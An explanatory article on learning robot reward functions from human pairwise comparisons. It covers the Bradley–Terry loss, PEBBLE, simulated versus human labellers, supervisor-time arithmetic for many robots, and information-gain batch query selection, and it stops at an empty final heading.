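# Learning Rewards from Human Comparisons When Many Robots Share Few Supervisors

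## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and why supervisor time runs out

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The program that controls the machine is called the agent. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Each action earns a number called the reward. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Textbooks mostly take the reward as given, but on a robot somebody has to decide what earns a reward and how much.

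In preference-based reinforcement learning, a supervisor (a person who answers questions about a robot's behaviour or otherwise helps it learn) watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. An algorithm then fits a reward function to many such choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Much of the later work on robots builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which made the idea work with deep neural networks. Each answer takes the supervisor only a few seconds, but one robot can need thousands of answers, and ten robots take up even more of the supervisor's time.

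### Why people do not simply write the reward

A reward for stacking one toy brick on another is harder to design than it looks. In the simulated experiments of *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a robot arm that received a reward only for a finished stack learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers then added partial rewards (reward shaping), giving 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it. Several versions failed. One arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Another never let go of the brick, because doing so would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. A third flipped the brick over, because the code measured the grasp from the wrong point on it. The arm learned the task only after the researchers added further rewards that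 rose smoothly with progress. On a physical robot, even those rewards would have required extra instruments to locate the bricks.

Rewards are also hard to design for navigation. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. A driving reward has to balance progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, comfort and the effect on everyone nearby, which a passenger and a regulator will weigh differently. The review found no established way to tell whether one reward function serves these people better than another. Because much of a trip's value comes only at its end, designers are also tempted to add rewards that hint at how to drive, and at least 13 of the 19 publications did so. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

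One sanity check that Knox and colleagues propose for a reward function is whether it ranks two drives the same way people do, in cases where people agree on the ranking. Most of the published functions they examined failed this kind of test. Learning from comparisons instead collects people's rankings first, then looks for a reward function that reproduces them.

### From answers to a reward model

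A comparison shows a supervisor two segments, that is, two short stretches of states and actions, usually as video. The answer is a label. The reward model, written $\hat r(s,a)$, is a function (nowadays a neural network) that scores each action $a$ in each state $s$. Adding its scores over a segment $\sigma$ gives the segment's predicted return, $\hat R(\sigma)$. To connect these scores to human choices, Christiano and colleagues use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

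$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)+\exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\hat R(\sigma^2)-\hat R(\sigma^1)\big)}$$

The left-hand side is the predicted probability that the supervisor prefers segment 1. Training then searches for the reward model that makes the actual labels most probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs:

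$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)}\Big[\,y\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+(1-y)\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the supervisor chose segment 1, 0 if the supervisor chose segment 2, and 0.5 for a tie. A supervisor who cannot compare the segments can say so, and that pair is excluded from the data.

Suppose the reward model predicts returns of 2 and 1 for two segments. The probability that the supervisor prefers the first segment is then $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 0.731. The loss for this pair is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$ if the supervisor prefers the first segment and $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$ if the supervisor prefers the second. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is also larger for the less expected answer, with a magnitude of 0.731 rather than 0.269.

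Predicted returns of 102 and 101 would give the same numbers, since the formula uses only their difference. The labels therefore can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before using them. They also assume that the supervisor answers at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from any single answer to about 3. Without that assumption, one accidental wrong answer on a pair with a predicted gap of 10 would produce a loss of about 10.

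The method needs many answers mainly because a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, while the network trained on these choices may have many thousands of adjustable parameters.

### The training loop

The reward model and the policy develop together, in a cycle:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces new behaviour.
2. The algorithm cuts segments out of that behaviour, pairs them up and sends some of the pairs to a supervisor.
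3. The algorithm refits the reward model to all labels so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning method improves the policy against the refitted reward model, and the cycle starts again.

In the system of Christiano and colleagues, these steps run at the same time, so the robot keeps moving while the supervisor thinks. The pairs sent in step 2 can be chosen carefully, and many researchers have tried to learn more from each question this way. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) is one example.

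The cycle has to repeat because early clips mostly show flailing. A reward model fitted to those clips has little basis for scoring competent behaviour, and a policy trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering labels throughout training improved results and prevented this kind of exploitation. Supervisors therefore have to provide labels while training runs, and usually cannot provide them all at the start.

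In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had a person drive a car inside a learned simulator for about five minutes, crashes included, and drew all their comparisons from that one recording. This worked for a racing game that a person can play with arrow keys. It is harder to do with robots that people cannot easily steer, and those robots are one reason for using comparisons.

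### The simulated teacher

Many of the label counts in this field come from simulated teachers, which are programs that answer the comparisons in place of people. Researchers take a task that already has a hand-written reward, hide the reward from the agent, and have the program use it to look up which segment scored higher. The program answers instantly, and because the true reward is known, the researchers can measure exactly how good the final policy is.

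Testing an algorithm with human labels takes a lot of time. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, ran each algorithm ten times on each of four tasks. If every run needed 1,000 labels at 5 seconds each (assumed figures), a person would need about 56 hours to label all 40 runs for one algorithm. Any change to the algorithm would mean collecting the labels again.

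A program that never makes mistakes is a poor substitute for a person, so Lee and colleagues built flawed versions. One chooses at random, with probabilities calculated from the true rewards using the Bradley–Terry formula. Another flips 10% of its answers. Others give more weight to the end of a segment, declare ties when the returns are close, or skip pairs when neither segment is good. The two algorithms they tested handled ties and skips well but often performed poorly when some labels were wrong. These error types are now standard, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to users who mark single segments as good or bad.

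On the eight simulated robotics tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, training with 700 human labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as labels from a simulated perfect teacher. Human labels worked better than simulated ones for a four-legged walker, apparently because people were instructed to favour an upright robot.

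In a newer comparison, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Human labels lowered the score from 108.1 to 90.8 on one walking dataset but raised it slightly on a hopping one. The averages also include two tasks with identical scripted scores, which looks like a copying error, so the scores for individual datasets deserve more trust than the averages.

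Human teachers sometimes judge segments by different criteria than simulated ones. In the user study of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each segment's true return printed above the clip. For some pairs, most of them still chose the lower-scoring segment because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or roundabout. Collecting more simulated labels would not reveal that preference. People may also need to give more labels. A result that took 1,000 simulated labels could take 2,000 human ones if the task resembles the worst of the 2017 cases.

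### Counting the hours

Two quantities describe the shortage. The feedback budget is the total number of labels a method may use. Feedback bandwidth is the number of labels that supervisors can give per unit of time. At 5 seconds a label, one supervisor has a bandwidth of 720 labels an hour. If $N$ learners (policies in training) each need $L$ labels, each label takes $t$ seconds, and $S$ supervisors share the work, then

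$$\text{hours per supervisor}=\frac{N\,L\,t}{3600\,S}$$

If ten learners each need 1,000 labels and one supervisor takes 5 seconds per label, the supervisor must answer for 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours without a break. These figures are illustrative, and the next section gives measured label counts for a robot arm. If the learners share nothing, the supervisor's hours grow in proportion to the number of learners.

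Five seconds per comparison is probably a little optimistic. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds, but their clips lasted only 1 to 2 seconds. In the driving experiments of Kazantzidis and colleagues, one person averaged 7.09 seconds and took 59 minutes to make 500 comparisons, while a second averaged 6.39 seconds. At 7.09 seconds per comparison, the ten learners would need almost 20 hours of labeling. Some questions also produce no label. When two people went through the same 600 pairs in a version that also asked about safety, both skipped 172 of them, some because the learned simulator had produced nonsense and some because the pair was ambiguous.

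The number of labels can also be far higher than 1,000. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that the 2017 method needs more than 5,500 labels per policy on Atari video games. At 5 seconds a label, ten policies would take one person more than 76 hours. People also tire, which the formula above ignores. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) include the supervisor's exhaustion among the conditions under which a system receives feedback.

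Supervisors can produce labels faster, however, if they answer several questions about each pair of clips, because much of their time goes into watching. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people answer separate questions, such as which attempt was faster and which was more careful. This cut the time per label by about half. For a robot that puts toast on a plate, 295 pairs yielded over 1,477 labels. Because these labels answer different questions, they cannot replace the same number of verdicts on overall quality. But they spare the supervisor some overall verdicts that have no clear answer, such as whether it is worse to handle toast with the gripper or to use the spatula and drop it.

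Hiring ten supervisors would solve the shortage of supervisor time for ten learners, but hiring would not help a hundred household robots with one owner each, because each robot has to learn its own owner's preferences.

When learners train at the same time, the supervisor's schedule also affects how long each one waits for labels. One supervisor who divides 720 labels an hour equally among ten learners gives each of them 72. All ten reach 1,000 labels at about the fourteenth hour, and until then each trains against a reward model fitted to too few labels. Serving them one after another takes the same total time, but the first learner has its 1,000 labels in under an hour and a half, while the last gets none for twelve and a half hours.

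### Three meanings of "many agents"

Whether the formula's $N$ multiplies the work depends on what the agents have in common. Researchers use "many agents" to describe three situations that differ in this respect.

Separate learners each train their own policy, for different tasks or different people. If one robot learns to open a door and another to close a drawer, a label on a door clip trains only the door robot's reward model. Two robots with the same task but different owners can need opposite labels for the same pair of clips. By default, then, each label helps only one learner, and the total number of labels needed is the number per learner multiplied by the number of learners. A label can help several learners only if an algorithm finds something that the tasks or people share, and it can do harm if the algorithm infers a similarity that doesn't exist.

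A fleet is a set of robots that run the same policy in separate environments. In the brick-stacking experiments of *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, for example, 16 simulated workers updated one shared set of parameters. Their reward was written by hand. If it were learned from comparisons instead, a single reward model could score all 16 workers. Each answer about one worker would help train the reward model used by all of them, so the amount of human feedback need not grow with the number of robots.

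A fleet gathers experience faster than a single robot, so the supervisor has less time to provide labels. In one version of the stacking task, 16 robots needed less than an hour of interaction. If that run had needed 1,000 labels at 5 seconds each, labeling would have taken the supervisor 83 minutes, and the robots would have finished first. Someone also has to help each robot that gets stuck, and sharing labels across the fleet doesn't remove that work.

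A team consists of several agents that act together in one environment, such as two arms carrying a tray. A clip shows their joint behaviour, so one answer gives information about every member, but it does not show how much each contributed. If the team's return is the sum of its members' rewards, the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on that sum, so a label in favour of one clip can raise the predicted reward of both the arm that did the lifting and the arm that got in the way.

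## PEBBLE and the number of comparisons one robot arm needs

One person can supply enough labels for a simple simulated robot in about an hour. Christiano and colleagues used 700 labels for each of their robotics tasks, which ranged from balancing a pendulum to walking on four legs. At their contractors' usual pace, that meant 35 to 58 minutes of work per task. Their longest experiments, on Atari games, took about 5 hours of human time. Robot arms have since required much more labeling.

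The 2017 counts are rough. Each human-labelled robotics result comes from a single training run, while the results with simulated teachers are averages of five runs. A member of the research team labelled two of the eight tasks, and contractors labelled the rest.

The team also taught behaviours that had no benchmark reward. Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg, learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 labels, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned from 800 labels to move forward on one leg.

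Christiano and colleagues thought that reducing the number of labels further would soon matter less. The computing for one Atari game cost them about $25, and 5,000 labels would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so labeling was no longer much more expensive than computing. That reasoning assumes hired labelers and a task that needs only a few thousand labels.

### How PEBBLE works

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) tried to get more out of each label by changing what the robot does before and between questions. Their algorithm, also called PEBBLE, adds three things to the usual training loop.

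**Exploration before the first question.** An untrained robot twitches at random, so its first clips look much alike and a supervisor learns little by comparing them. PEBBLE therefore lets the robot explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question. During this time the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state and $s_t^{k}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states the robot has visited. An arm that hovers over the same patch of table stays close to its old states and gets little reward, so it learns to go elsewhere. By the time the supervisor arrives, the clips show different movements, and some are visibly better than others.

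PEBBLE fits three neural networks to the supervisor's labels and uses them together as its reward model. Such an ensemble can also be used to choose which pairs of segments the supervisor compares. Christiano and colleagues had already used this method, called ensemble disagreement, in 2017. The algorithm draws many candidate pairs (in the 2017 work, ten times as many as the supervisor would compare), and each network predicts the probability that the supervisor will prefer the first segment. The algorithm then shows the supervisor the pairs for which these predictions vary most.

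Suppose three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair. Their variance is 0.107, and either answer from the supervisor will contradict at least one network's prediction. For another pair, all three networks predict 0.5, perhaps because the two segments are equally good. The variance is zero, so disagreement sampling skips the pair, even though none of the networks can predict which segment the supervisor will prefer.

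By default, the original version of PEBBLE picks pairs by entropy, which is highest when the predicted probability is close to 0.5, though people often describe it as using disagreement sampling. Entropy sampling would rank the second pair at the top. In practice the two rules performed similarly. Both beat random choice on a four-legged walker, and neither helped on two easier locomotion tasks. On the arm tasks, the choice of rule made little difference to closing a drawer or opening a window, and the uncertainty-based rules generally did better on the rest. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement sampling made results worse on some tasks, and they called it a crude approximation.

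The 2017 system used on-policy reinforcement learning, which trains the policy on experience it has just gathered, then discards that experience. This is wasteful, but it copes well with a reward model that keeps changing. PEBBLE uses an off-policy method, soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores every step in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. Each stored step carries a reward from whichever reward model was in use at the time, so PEBBLE relabels old experience when the reward model changes.

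An early reward model might give 0.8 to an arm that presses on the front of a drawer, because in the other early clips the arm never touched the drawer. If the supervisor later prefers clips in which the gripper hooks the handle, the refitted model might give pressing only 0.1. The buffer would still hold thousands of pressing steps marked 0.8, and a policy trained on them would keep learning to press. PEBBLE avoids this by using the refitted model to overwrite every reward in the buffer.

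Relabelling uses computer time but no supervisor time, and it saves labels for two reasons. First, each new answer corrects the scores of the robot's past behaviour as well as its future behaviour. Second, a policy that can reuse old experience needs fewer steps to become competent. PEBBLE's questions come at fixed step intervals, so a shorter training run can mean fewer rounds of questions.

Lee and colleagues tested the additions separately on the four-legged walker, with 1,400 labels each time. Relabelling improved the result considerably, and exploration improved it further. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 simulated labels did as well as SAC with the true reward. Preference PPO, their updated version of the 2017 method, did not match its own true-reward baseline, even with 2,100 labels.

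The researchers also taught a few behaviours by labelling one-second clips by hand, which took at most an hour of human time. A cart learned to swing a pole from 50 labels, and a four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 labels, compared with 900 in 2017. In another trial, 200 labels taught a two-legged robot to walk on both legs. A robot trained on the benchmark's own reward had reached top scores using only one leg. The researchers gave the labels themselves and judged the results by eye, so an outsider might need more labels.

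### What the arm tasks cost

The label counts for manipulation come from a simulated benchmark, *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), which has 50 tasks for one robot arm, a Sawyer, at a table. The arm opens doors, closes drawers, presses buttons and pushes objects. Each action moves the gripper in three dimensions and sets the force of its fingers. Each observation is 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal. The positions of objects and goals change between attempts, so a policy can't succeed by memorising where the drawer is.

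Yu and colleagues designed the tasks to overlap. Opening a door and opening a drawer both involve pushing or grasping something, but the door turns on a hinge and the drawer slides. For some starting positions, closing a drawer is almost the same task as pushing a block. They meant the overlap to help algorithms that learn many tasks together, but the seven algorithms they tried struggled with as few as ten tasks. A revised edition, *Meta-World+* (2025), still has 50 tasks and one Sawyer arm.

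Each task comes with a hand-written reward, the sum of terms for reaching, grasping and placing, that a simulated teacher can use. PEBBLE learned six of the tasks from such a teacher. The table gives the label budgets from the paper's appendix and the time a person would need at 5 seconds per label.

| Tasks | Label budgets | Hours for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Three locomotion tasks | 400, 700 and 1,400 | 0.6, 1.0 and 1.9 |
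| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 | 3.5, 6.9 and 13.9 |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 and 50,000 | 34.7 and 69.4 |

With these budgets, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in all six arm tasks. Later work cites 25,000 labels for opening a drawer and up to 50,000 for some tasks. PEBBLE's appendix lists both numbers as budgets for Sweep Into and Drawer Open together, without assigning one to each task. The researchers also chose these limits in advance, so a task with a budget of 25,000 labels may have needed fewer.

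A supervisor could not give these labels in one sitting, either. For the two tasks that needed the most labels, PEBBLE collected 128 of them after every 4,800 steps. Reaching 25,000 labels at that rate requires 195 rounds, and each round would take a person almost 11 minutes. None of the paper's human trials involved the arm, so these counts all come from a perfect simulated teacher.

Label counts also depend on how much behaviour each clip shows. PEBBLE's arm clips were 10 steps long. B-Pref used 25-step clips and gave PEBBLE budgets of 10,000 and 20,000 labels on Sweep Into. A supervisor would watch 500,000 steps to judge either 10,000 pairs of 25-step clips or 25,000 pairs of 10-step clips, even though the first takes 60% fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues had found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, and that beyond a certain length the time to judge a clip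 grew in proportion to its length. If that holds for arms, 60% fewer labels would save much less than 60% of the supervisor's time. Very short clips are also inefficient, because people need a moment to work out what they are looking at.

### Wrong answers and the timing of questions

In B-Pref, wrong labels hurt the performance of both PEBBLE and Preference PPO. One standard remedy is to soften every label, counting a "yes" as 0.95 instead of 1 and a "no" as 0.05 instead of 0, but this barely helped PEBBLE.

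On the four-legged walker, a teacher that declared ties or skipped poor pairs produced better policies than a perfect teacher, which always picked the segment with the higher reward. A perfect teacher picks a winner even when two segments barely differ, and the reward model is then trained to treat that tiny difference as a real preference. Pressing "tie" is therefore a reasonable answer to a close question for a supervisor with little time.

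The same experiments partly support asking about uncertain pairs. Disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties, and so fewer clear answers, than other rules, but they led to higher returns on the walker. Choosing pairs to cover many different states did no better than choosing at random and took longer to compute.

Lee and colleagues also varied the timing of the questions. Keeping the total fixed, they compared rounds of equal size with rounds that started at double that size and shrank, and with rounds that started at half that size and grew. In most environments, the schedule did not make a big difference. Labels still have to arrive throughout training, as the failures with labels collected only at the start showed, but their timing can apparently be somewhat uneven. This matters for a supervisor who has to divide attention between several learners. The experiment did not test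 what happens when the supervisor is absent for half the run.

### Simulated labels against a crowd

B-Pref's flawed teachers are programs, and B-Pref did not check them against people. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared the usual perfect teacher, also a program, with people on a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps and received 1,000 labels in ten rounds of 100, the last at step 190,000. The labels came either from the program or from a majority vote of 50 people on each pair.

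The score below is the policy's return as a fraction of what SAC earned with the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Crowd, up to last round | Program, up to last round | Crowd, after last round | Program, after last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

While labels were still coming in, policies trained on crowd labels and on simulated labels performed almost equally well. Afterwards, the policies trained on simulated labels did better, especially on standing, the easiest task. But in a separate test of the first round, with identical clips and 20,000 steps of training, crowd labels did better on standing, walking and running, scoring 0.87 on walking against 0.69 for simulated labels. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the crowd often declaring ties, which the program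 never did, and this fits the B-Pref result.

They attribute the later gap to people finding it hard to rank two clips that are both nearly right. One of their measurements fits this explanation poorly. Agreement among the 50 people rose during training, from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement. If the question had become too hard, people should have agreed less. The crowd may instead have been applying a consistent standard that differed from the benchmark's reward. Because that reward both generated the simulated labels and scored the final policies, any such difference would put policies trained on the crowd's labels at a disadvantage. The results can't separate the two explanations, but the gap after the last round is real under the benchmark's measure, and a comparison count obtained with a perfect teacher is probably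 too low for the final stage of training.

Using the budget only for pairs that people agree about did not work either. After one round, walking scored 0.56 with the 100 pairs that had the highest agreement and 0.87 with 100 random ones.

The crowd was also far better than one supervisor could be. Its 2,033 members gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 answers, to produce labels for three tasks. At 5 seconds per answer, that is nearly 390 hours of work. A supervisor labeling alone would also not have 49 other people to outvote a mistake.

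### Drones, and whether the cost has fallen

Most of this evidence comes from simulation, and physical robots trained from people's comparisons remain uncommon. In one recent example, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained policies in a simulator and then flew them on a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training. The manoeuvres included a vertical figure of eight and the powerloop, a series of vertical loops. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, reports that the powerloop policy learned from 1,000 labels given by a human annotator.

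Their method also uses an ensemble, but lets its disagreement affect the reward model itself. Each segment gets a mean predicted return $m$ and a spread $s$, which measures how far the networks differ. In place of the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted preference is

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts a 92% chance that the first segment wins. If both spreads are 2, the chance falls to 64%. The policy also earns a bonus in states where the networks disagree, which sends the drone towards behaviour that the next questions can clarify. Before each refit, the algorithm resets the network that did worst on the newest labels.

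With 1,000 simulated labels, this method reached 88.4% of the performance of a policy trained on a hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for Preference PPO. However, the hand-written reward is a questionable benchmark. Merk and colleagues found that it agreed with human judgement on only 60.7% of comparisons, where random guessing would agree on about half, so a policy that scored 100% could still fly in a way people dislike.

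The drone experiment shows that about a thousand answers can be enough to teach a difficult skill that works on real hardware. But the questions concerned simulated flights, so the experiment doesn't show that physical robots are easy to train this way. The simulator could produce tens of millions of steps of practice without wearing out hardware, and an arm that handles toast or cloth may not have a simulator that good.

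Since 2017, the number of labels needed for Hopper's backflip has fallen from 900 to 50, if the two backflips were equally good. Simulated walking shows no clear decline, with experiments from 2017 to 2025 mostly using between 400 and 1,400 labels. Part of the reason is that researchers usually fix the number of labels and report how good the policy becomes, so a better algorithm raises the score instead of lowering the label count. On Walker-walk, for example, the drone method raised the best score from 719 to 815 with the same 1,000 simulated labels, while training on the true reward gave 931.

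The number of comparisons needed for arm tasks shows no clear trend either. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, still used simulated datasets of 10,000 segments for Sweep Into and other tasks, though they did not look for the smallest number that would work. The toast task of Torne and colleagues (2026) needed only a few hundred pairs, but it differs too much from Meta-World's tasks to compare directly. The largest reported reduction in labels on arm tasks, about twentyfold, comes from pre-training the reward model on labels from other tasks. For an arm that starts from scratch, the best-documented range is still PEBBLE's 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. If ten arms each learned a different task like drawer opening, at 25,000 labels per task, one supervisor would need 347 hours to provide the labels.

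## Choosing the most informative comparison

A supervisor's answer teaches a robot nothing if the robot could have predicted it or the supervisor was guessing. An algorithm that avoids both kinds of question could need fewer labels than the thousands PEBBLE needed for one arm. PEBBLE selects questions using ensemble disagreement and entropy, which indicate only roughly which questions are worth asking. For rewards with only a few parameters, researchers can calculate in advance how useful an answer is expected to be.

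### A belief over reward weights

Later work builds on *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), in which Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues assumed that the reward for a trajectory (a short run of the robot from start to finish) is a weighted sum of a few features. An engineer picks the features, so only the weights are unknown. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) describe a simulated car with four features: its distance from the nearest lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other vehicles.

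Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the features of trajectory $\xi$ and $w$ the weights. The features of trajectories $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ differ by $\psi=\phi(\xi_A)-\phi(\xi_B)$, so their rewards differ by $w^\top\psi$. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this reward difference into the probability of each answer.

Instead of fitting networks to the labels, as PEBBLE does, the algorithm keeps a belief $p(w)$, a probability distribution over all the weights that could be true. The belief covers weight vectors of length at most 1, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory is better. After each answer $I$, Bayes' rule updates it:

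$$p(w\mid I)\propto p(I\mid w)\,p(w)$$

If a supervisor prefers the slower of two otherwise identical drives, weights that penalise speed become more probable and weights that reward it less probable. Soon no simple formula describes the belief, so Bıyık and Sadigh approximate it with 1,000 weight vectors drawn from it at random. They also use these vectors to choose the next comparison.

### Volume removal and information gain

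The 2017 method scores a comparison by how much of the belief its answer will rule out. Each answer lowers the probability of the weights that predicted it poorly, and the amount lost is the volume removed. The algorithm can't know which answer will come, so it counts the smaller of the two losses:

$$\text{VR}=\min\big\{\mathbb E_w[1-p(\text{first}\mid w)],\ \mathbb E_w[1-p(\text{second}\mid w)]\big\}$$

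The two terms add up to 1, so the highest possible score is 0.5. A comparison gets this score whenever both answers are equally likely, averaged over the algorithm's belief.

Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, measured in bits. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in 2019, and Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, write it as

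$$\text{IG}=H(w)-\mathbb E_I[H(w\mid I)]=\sum_{I}\mathbb E_w\!\left[p(I\mid w)\log_2\frac{p(I\mid w)}{\mathbb E_{w'}[p(I\mid w')]}\right]$$

where $H$ is entropy. The same quantity is also a difference between two uncertainties about the answer. One is the algorithm's uncertainty now, and the other is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true weights, because people do not always answer consistently.

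Suppose only two rewards are possible and both are equally likely. The supervisor would answer "first" to comparison A with probability 0.9 under one reward and 0.1 under the other. For comparison B the probability is 0.5 under both.

| Comparison | P("first"), reward 1 | P("first"), reward 2 | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

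For both comparisons, the supervisor is equally likely to give either answer, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. For A, knowing the true reward would reduce that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the answer provides 0.53 bits of information about the reward. If the supervisor says "first", the probability of reward 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9. For B, the two answers would be equally likely even if the true reward were known, so the answer provides no information, and the probability of reward 1 stays at 0.5 after either answer. Volume removal gives both comparisons the maximum score.

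A pair like B is easy to produce by accident. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that has to learn how fast its owner wants to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better splits the range in half, but the owner couldn't feel the difference. Asking about 22 and 28 mph splits the range at the same point, and the owner could answer. Information gain is higher for the second question because the answer depends more on what the owner wants and less on chance.

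### Ten questions at a time

Choosing every question this carefully takes a lot of computing. In the 2018 experiments, which still used volume removal, finding one question took 79 to 189 seconds, because after each answer the algorithm had to redraw its 1,000 weight vectors and search the possible pairs of trajectories again. A supervisor who answers in 5 seconds would spend nearly the whole session waiting, and participants in an earlier user study had complained about the speed.

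Bıyık and Sadigh choose ten questions before collecting any answers. The 2024 version of their algorithm creates 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance, scores them all by information gain, keeps the best 200 and selects a batch of ten from those.

Taking the ten highest-scoring comparisons works badly because the best one usually has near-copies that score almost as well. If two of the ten are copies of comparison A, the first answer provides 0.53 bits and the second adds only 0.21. This assumes that the supervisor's mistakes on the two copies are independent. Someone who sees nearly the same pair twice will probably give the same answer for the same reason, in which case the second answer adds even less.

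Ideally, the algorithm would find the ten questions whose answers would together provide the most information. But there are about $2.25\times10^{16}$ ways to choose ten questions from 200, so it has to use an approximate method. One is successive elimination, which finds the two most similar questions in the set, discards the less informative one and repeats until ten remain.

Biyik and colleagues get better results from a determinantal point process (DPP), a probability distribution that favours varied sets. Let $q_i$ be the information gain of question $i$. The similarity $S_{ij}$ of two questions is 1 if their feature differences are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing a group $G$ is

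$$P(G)\propto\det L_G,\qquad L_{ij}=q_i\,S_{ij}\,q_j,\qquad S_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $L_G$ contains the rows and columns of $L$ for the questions in $G$, and $\sigma$ sets how far apart two questions must be to count as different. For a group of two, the determinant is $q_1^2q_2^2(1-S_{12}^2)$, which is zero if the questions are identical.

Suppose three questions have gains of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.40 bits. The first two are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.99, while the first and third have a similarity of 0.2. The determinant is 0.0015 for the first two questions and 0.043 for the first and third, so the second pair is almost 29 times as probable. Finding the most probable group of ten is intractable, so the algorithm builds the batch greedily, each time adding the question that raises the determinant most.

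Batching cut the time per question to roughly 3 or 4 seconds in the 2024 experiments, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when questions were chosen one at a time. It also lets several people work at once, since every question in a batch exists before the first answer arrives. If ten people split six batches of ten, each person answers six questions. At 5 seconds per answer, the 60 answers still take 5 minutes of total labour, but the labeling finishes in 30 seconds. But the questions in a batch are chosen using slightly older information than if they were chosen in sequence, so the learner may need more answers overall.

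Batch methods perform much better than their existing guarantee suggests. For greedy selection and successive elimination, Bıyık and Sadigh prove that a batch method removes at least $1-\epsilon$ times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, after asking $b\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions, where $b$ is the batch size. With batches of ten and $\epsilon=0.1$, that means about 23 times as many questions. The proof assumes that nine of the ten questions in each batch are useless, but good batches are designed to avoid useless questions.

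### Simulated users and ten real ones

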